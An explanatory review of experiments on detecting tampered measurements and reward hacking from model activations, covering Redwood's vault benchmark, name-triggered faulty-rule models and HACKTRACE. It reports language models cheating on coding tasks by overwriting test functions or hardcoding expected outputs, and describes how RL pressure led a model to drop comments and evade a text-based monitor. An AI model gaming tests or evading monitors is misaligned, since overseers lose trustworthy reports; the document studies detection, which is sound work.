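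To check whether the detector's signal keeps its meaning as cases get harder, a tester can fit the detector only to easy cases and try it on harder ones that experts can still settle with a lot of work. If its accuracy falls steadily as the cases get harder, the signal's meaning is probably changing. If its accuracy holds up, that is encouraging, but the plans that matter most are harder than any the experts can settle.

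The last assumption fails if training or a deliberate attacker has made the predictor's internals look normal during tampering. In that case, the lack of an alarm is no evidence that the diamond is safe. Most cryptographers also believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center plans to watch networks while they train.

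## Testing detectors when the readings agree

Finding out whether these assumptions hold for a particular predictor takes experiments as well as argument. Experimenters can stage tampering, record which cases they tampered with, and measure how well a detector finds them. But in a careless experiment, a detector that would be useless in the vault can get an excellent score.

### What makes a test fair

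The tester should compare only cases with identical readings. Roger and colleagues compare real positives, where the readings all look good because the result is good, with fake positives, where they all look good even though the result isn't. Because the readings are identical, the tampering is perfect by construction, and any AUROC above 0.5 must come from data other than the readings.

The other data may let a detector score well by identifying the problem rather than the cheating. Suppose a tester runs a coding agent 100 times on each of two problems, and the agent cheats in 10 runs on the easy problem and 90 runs on the hard one. A detector that only identifies the problem, and gives runs on the hard one a higher score, has an AUROC of 0.90. If the tester compares only runs on the same problem, the detector's AUROC falls to 0.5.

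The tester also has to keep the record of tampering from the detector until scoring, because the vault's owner has no such record. The tester has to make even small choices without it, such as which layer of the network to read. On a text-sentiment task, the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried on the language model Mistral 7B had an average AUROC of 0.49, while the best reached 0.76. An owner without labels couldn't have known which one to use.

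Anyone who reports an AUROC should also report the detection rate at a low false alarm rate. If the suspicion scores of honest and tampered cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 catches only about 41% of tampered cases when it flags 1% of honest ones.

Finally, the tester should try a detector that reads the model's input but not its activations. If it does as well as one that reads the activations, using the activations may save some work, but the test gives no sign that they contain evidence a detector reading only the input would miss.

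### A vault written in Python

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the first benchmark of this kind in 2023. The best known of its four datasets simulates the vault with short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, lets a "protector" take up to four actions and a "robber" up to five, and prints three readings: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a list of the contents. The result is good if the diamond is still in the vault at the end.

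In one of Roger and colleagues' examples of a fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and each reading looks good for a different reason.

| Reading | Why it looks good without the diamond |
|---|---|
| Shine | The protector replaced the function that measures shine |
| Hardness | The protector left an equally hard rock in the vault |
| List of contents | The protector replaced the function that prints the list |

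Redwood wrote 29 "easy" action templates, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 "hard" ones, which can. The trusted set contains 5,000 programs that use only easy actions. The untrusted set contains 20,000 programs that mix easy and hard actions, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake ones. A detector may learn from the programs and readings in both sets, but it has no labels for whether the diamond is really there in the untrusted set.

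The other three datasets have the same structure.

| Dataset | Readings | What the detector has to judge | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records | Whether the money is really in the account | Stories in very simple English |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | Whether the original text met the condition that should trigger all three | Texts with a separate set of conditions |
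| Programs | Whether a program passes each of 5 to 10 tests | Whether the program is correct | Programs of four lines or fewer |

GPT-4 wrote the stories, and its answers also determined what the auditor would find and whether the money was there. In the programs dataset, the fake positives are mostly wrong programs that happen to pass, such as one that computes 2*x* instead of *x* + *y* and is tested only on inputs where *x* equals *y*. These programs involve no tampering, but they pose a similar problem for the detector.

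This benchmark also tests whether a detector can accept an honest but unfamiliar success, because the untrusted real positives involve actions that never appear in the trusted set. However, the vault test leaves out a difficult group that makes up half of the programs Redwood's generator produces. In these programs, the diamond is safe, but at least one reading would have looked good even without it. Roger and colleagues exclude them because a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering should disagree about them, and either detector would remove the incentive to tamper.

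### Learning from failed fakes

All of Redwood's main techniques start with a language model trained to predict the readings from the text. The most successful technique overall, probing for evidence of tampering, relies on contradictions between readings. If the shine reading looks good and the hardness reading does not, something has probably interfered with one of them. An engineer trains a probe on the predictor's activations to separate these contradictory cases from trusted ones, then applies it to cases in which every reading looks good. The engineer hopes that successful tampering produces activations similar to those produced by failed tampering.

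This resembles removing parts of a plan until two cameras disagree, except that the contradictions are already in the data. It needs no labelled example of a successful fake, but it works only if contradictions are a sign of tampering. In the programs dataset they aren't, because an innocent mistake often makes a program pass some tests and fail others.

The probe can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. In one version of the stories, Redwood stated outright whether the auditor's findings would conflict or reveal interference. The probe could then separate its training cases using that statement, but the statement doesn't help detect a perfect fake, which produces no conflict, and the technique failed. When Roger and colleagues instead trained a whole model from scratch to make the same distinction, some versions reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95.

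Another technique, probing after concept erasure (PACE), removes the concept "the readings look good" from the activations before training the probe, because trusted labels don't distinguish it from "the diamond is there". Suppose the predictor has just two activations. *M* is 1 if all the readings look good, and *D* is 1 if the diamond is there.

In the untrusted set, four out of five cases with good readings are real, so their average activations are *M* = 1 and *D* = 0.8. Suppose both activations are 0 in every case without good readings. PACE removes the direction between the two averages, which leaves only *D* − 0.8*M*. Its average is the same whether or not the readings look good.

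| Case | *M* | *D* | *D* − 0.8*M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Visible theft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake positive | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |

The trusted set contains only real positives and real negatives, so the probe learns that a higher number means the diamond is there. The fake positive then gets the lowest score, although the probe never trained on one.

The same calculation suggests that PACE will work poorly when fakes are rare. If only 1% of the cases with good readings were fake, the combination would be *D* − 0.99*M*, and the trusted cases would differ by just 0.01, which a little noise would hide. This fits Redwood's results, in which PACE beat probing for evidence of tampering when fake positives were common relative to real ones, but the evidence probe stayed accurate over a wider range.

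When a shortcut fits every labelled case, the labels can't determine what a model should learn. To handle this ambiguity, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a set of concepts instead of one. In the vault, the set would ideally include "the diamond is there" and "the readings look good" as separate concepts, but the owner would still have to work out which was which.

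Exclusion fine-tuning is meant to change the predictor. The predictor makes a forecast for each reading and a separate forecast of whether all of them will look good. Engineers train the individual forecasts on every case, but they don't train the "all good" forecast on untrusted cases in which all the readings look good. The predictor should then learn that a diamond makes all the readings look good, without learning that faking each of the three readings separately does the same. For a fake positive, it would forecast three good readings but give a low probability to "all good". The two-sensor proposal relied on a similar difference between explaining each reading and explaining them together.

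On the vault, exclusion fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 0.89. But a simpler version that dropped the untrusted cases with good readings reached 0.90, so Roger and colleagues doubt that their explanation accounts for the success. The technique performed poorly on the stories.

### How close the scores come to the ceiling

A tester who has the true labels can estimate how well a detector could perform. Redwood trained a probe on the predictor's activations using the labels it had withheld from the other techniques, which gives a rough ceiling for any linear probe. Redwood also trained the whole network on those labels. This gives a looser ceiling, because the network may learn something about tampering that it didn't represent before.

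| Dataset | Best technique | Compared with the probe trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | Probing for evidence of tampering (0.93) | Roger and colleagues' descriptions conflict |
| Stories | Probing for evidence of tampering | Clearly below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering | Clearly below |
| Programs | The simplest baselines | Far below |

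Roger and colleagues write in their vault results that no technique comes close to the ceiling, but in their summary of the datasets they write that four do. In their discussion, they write that techniques almost match the ceiling on both the vault and the stories. The best technique on the vault has an AUROC of 0.93, and no AUROC can exceed 1, so it is at most 0.07 below the ceiling. Someone could fairly call that close, but a detector with that AUROC puts 7% of pairs in the wrong order. If the ceiling is near 1, that is many times more mistakes than the probe with true labels makes.

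How many real positives a detector wrongly flags depends on where the owner sets the threshold. Roger and colleagues show that an owner can choose a threshold without labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores, one for real positives and one for fake positives. They aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the evidence probe let through 3.8%. If the two curves had equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would have to flag about 38% of the real positives to reach that 3.8% rate. That is a lot of good defences to discard, though an owner who can easily generate more plans might accept it.

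Some low scores are probably due to a weak predictor. On the programs dataset, the model's forecasts of individual test results had an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for individual readings in the vault. A model that predicts test results poorly is unlikely to represent whether the program is correct.

On the stories, probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fakes as more honest than real successes. This may be because Redwood deliberately filled the honest stories with hacking, forgery and identity theft as ways to make money. A detector that learned what honest plans look like from simple, innocent examples could easily rate a calm account of a fraud as more honest than a lurid account of a plan that works.

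In the vault experiments, Redwood withheld a quarter of the hard action templates from training, and the detectors did about as well on programs that used the withheld templates. The detectors hadn't simply memorised particular tricks, although the same people wrote both the withheld tricks and the ones used in training.

Most importantly, the program that the predictor reads contains the tampering, and any competent programmer could find the line that replaces the shine function. The vault's owner couldn't do the same with a long list of motor commands. Redwood also replaced Python's keywords and other common words with arbitrary letters, and neither the forecasts nor the detectors got much worse. Roger and colleagues take this as a hint that the models rely mostly on patterns in the data and not on an understanding of code. The 0.93 therefore shows that a probe can find evidence of tampering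 without labelled fakes when people can read that evidence too, but not that it could find evidence people can't read.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Johnston and colleagues tested a different case, where a model reaches the same answer by two methods. Their models answer correctly for Alice-like names and follow a faulty rule for Bob-like ones, but the faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. For example, a rule that checked only the last digit would correctly accept 23 + 45 = 68, although it would also accept 23 + 45 = 78.

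The cases in which both rules give the same answer most closely match real and fake positives. Because the output is identical, a detector has to rely on something other than the output. Johnston and colleagues report these cases separately, with scores averaged over their tasks.

| Best detector | Learns from | AUROC on Mistral 7B | AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Trusted cases and unlabelled test cases | 0.926 | 0.806 |
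| Online | Trusted cases only | 0.860 | 0.763 |

An offline detector examines a whole batch of suspect cases at once, while an online one has to judge the first suspicious case when it arrives. The best offline method looks for directions in which the activations vary much more in the test cases than in the trusted ones. This can pick out a single informative activation among 4,000. If half of the test cases shift that activation by 5 standard deviations, its variance rises to 7.25 times the normal value, so it stands out. If only 1% of them do, its variance rises by a quarter, which chance variation in the other activations could easily exceed.

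The offline scores may be too optimistic for a vault where tampering is rare, because the Bob-like cases in this experiment weren't rare. An owner also can't wait for a batch if the first bad plan loses the diamond.

### Names and tasks

Earlier scores on this kind of test were higher. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on the original data, which used only the names Alice and Bob, and nearly 0.99 on the tasks where models had learned the two behaviours most distinctly.

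Johnston and colleagues added more names, so a detector could no longer succeed just by noticing that the name wasn't "Alice". With these names, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B averaged 0.816, although the two averages don't cover exactly the same tasks.

The names may still help the detectors. To switch between two behaviours, a model has to work out which group a name belongs to, and a detector might respond to that group instead of the faulty rule. This seems to have happened on modular addition (clock arithmetic), where detectors told the two groups of names apart with an average AUROC of 0.88 even though Mistral's behaviour hardly differed between them.

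These scores are averages over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried, and they include cases where the two rules give different answers. There are also very large differences between tasks, which the averages don't show.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

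Llama had learned both behaviours on the population and sentiment tasks, so there was something to detect, but the detectors did no better than guessing. The population questions also had the same flaw as the science questions, because the answer was "true" for the easy ones and "false" for the hard ones.

Using several detectors together may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the scores of activation-based detectors correlated with one another at 0.97 to 0.99, so these detectors tended to fail in the same places. Detectors based on how much each attention head affects the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activation-based detectors brought no improvement.

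This is a poor basis for trusting a detector on a new task. An owner who tested one on arithmetic would conclude it was nearly perfect and have no warning that it might be useless on questions about cities.

### Code that passes its tests

In both of these experiments, people wrote the tampering or the faulty rule. More recent work studies language models that themselves cheat on programming tasks, which is closer to how developers will encounter the problem.

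A tester first has to find out which successes are real. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a setting where a model can overwrite the function that tests its code. The researchers run a separate test that the model can't change, and sort each attempt by its behaviour and its result.

| | Passes the separate test | Fails the separate test |
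|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the test function | Correct, with attempted hacking | Hacking if the code passes its own version, otherwise attempted hacking |
| Leaves it alone | Correct | Incorrect |

In the top left cell, the model interfered with the readings and did the task anyway, so this cell resembles the group that Redwood excluded. A tester has to decide in advance whether a detector should flag such cases.

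Hidden tests alone can't show whether a model cheated. A program written without cheating may fail one because of an ordinary bug, and a program that exploits the visible tests may pass. A model can also cheat and still fail the tests it can see. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of hacking, describes attempts in which this happened to Claude after it wrote the expected answers to a few test cases into its code.

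*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that does read activations. The researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B problems from programming contests and up to three attempts at each. The model could edit the tests in one version but not in the other, where it could still cheat by recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then examined the final files and labelled each run for signs of a shortcut, whether or not the shortcut had worked.

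This labels each run separately. Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor instead learned to tell a hacking version of a model from an ordinary one, so it might partly have learned stylistic differences between them.

Jiang and colleagues' simplest successful detector scores every token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, using the activations at two layers, and averages the eight highest scores. Averaging only the highest scores suits cheating that takes only a line or two of a long program. They tested the detector on 315 problems it hadn't trained on, comparing only runs on the same problem. Its average AUROC was 0.987 overall and 0.993 among runs that passed tests the model couldn't edit. Those runs all have the same visible result, so the second figure best matches the vault.

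A detector that combined activation scores with simple features of the final files caught 99% of shortcuts while flagging 1% of honest runs.

These scores are far better than Redwood's or Johnston and colleagues', but the detector's task was much easier. It trained on more than 26,000 labelled shortcuts, while the vault's owner has few or none. GPT-5.4 could also recognise the shortcuts from the files, so other methods could too. The simple features of the files gave an AUROC of 0.985 without any activations. Qwen3-8B reached 0.995 on the runs with fixed tests just by reading the files and judging them, compared with 0.997 for the activation detector.

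On those runs, the activation detector mostly saves time. It adds about 3 milliseconds, while a separate reading by the same model takes about 36. When the model could edit the tests, its own judgement of the files was much worse, at 0.672, while the activation detector reached 0.981. The simple file features still did slightly better, at 0.991.

The activations are also available before the program is finished. Halfway through the model's last attempt, the detector already had an AUROC of 0.917. In the vault example, early detection might let the owner stop the system if it were an agent acting step by step.

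Another concern is that the original instructions encouraged cheating. They told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and the version with fixed tests explicitly allowed it to print the expected outputs. Jiang and colleagues removed this encouragement and ran the detectors unchanged on 4,000 new runs with fixed tests. The model took shortcuts in only 37 of them. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on the original data, the activation detector caught 73% of the shortcuts and flagged about 0.1% of the honest runs, or roughly 27 correct alarms and 4 false ones. That is a respectable result when under 1% of runs contain shortcuts, though 37 shortcuts on 10 problems is a small sample.

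Performance depended heavily on which attempts were labeled as tampering in training. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on shortcuts that had worked, and counted failed attempts as honest, most of the detectors ranked attempts to edit the tests as less suspicious than honest runs. The detectors' AUROCs for detecting attempts ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. Training on all attempts raised these to between 0.96 and 0.998 for the detectors that use activations. Failed tampering was also valuable training data for Redwood's evidence probe.

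### When training pushes against the detector

Redwood's programs came from a fixed collection, so the experiment included no search for programs that could get past the detector. A vault that searches for plans with low suspicion scores would constantly select for plans that get past the detector.

Jiang and colleagues applied some of this pressure by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded the model only for passing the visible tests, it cheated in 82% to 91% of its passing solutions. When they also subtracted a large penalty based on the activation detector's score, that share fell to between 1% and 5%, and the share of all attempts that passed honestly rose from at most 8% to about 30%.

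A detector that relied on the words in the files failed this test. Its AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. By then, the model had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating code. Nearly half of the model's passing solutions were cheats, and the activation detector, which had played no part in that training run, flagged 96% of those cheats.

However, a penalty based on simple features of the files' structure and contents, instead of activations, also held up under this pressure for 240 steps, with about 1% of passing solutions being cheats. The size of the penalty matters as well as the detector's accuracy. If the penalty is smaller than the reward for passing, a cheat that the detector catches can still score higher than an honest failure. When the activation penalty was half the size of the reward, 81% of passing solutions were cheats.

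The training lasted at most 360 steps, and nobody designed an attack specifically to fool the activation detector. A search over millions of plans would be a harder test, especially if it could exploit any plan the detector misclassified.

### Testing for evidence that people can't read

In all these experiments, the clue was in the Python program, the name in the prompt or the finished code, all of which a person could inspect. The readings or answers agreed exactly, so the scores show that a detector can succeed against perfect tampering by using data other than the readings. They don't show that activations reveal a fake when the rest of the data looks innocent to everyone who examines it.

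A tester could get closer to this by hiding the clue behind a computation. Many switches scattered through a long plan could jointly decide whether a screen goes up, and the image would look good either way. The tester would check that people and ordinary text classifiers can't tell which plans put up a screen, and that the predictor correctly forecasts what happens when a screen is badly placed. If both checks passed, they would train the activation detector on simple plans and score it on the long ones. The tester chose the switches, so they would know which diamonds were gone even though nobody reading the plans could tell.
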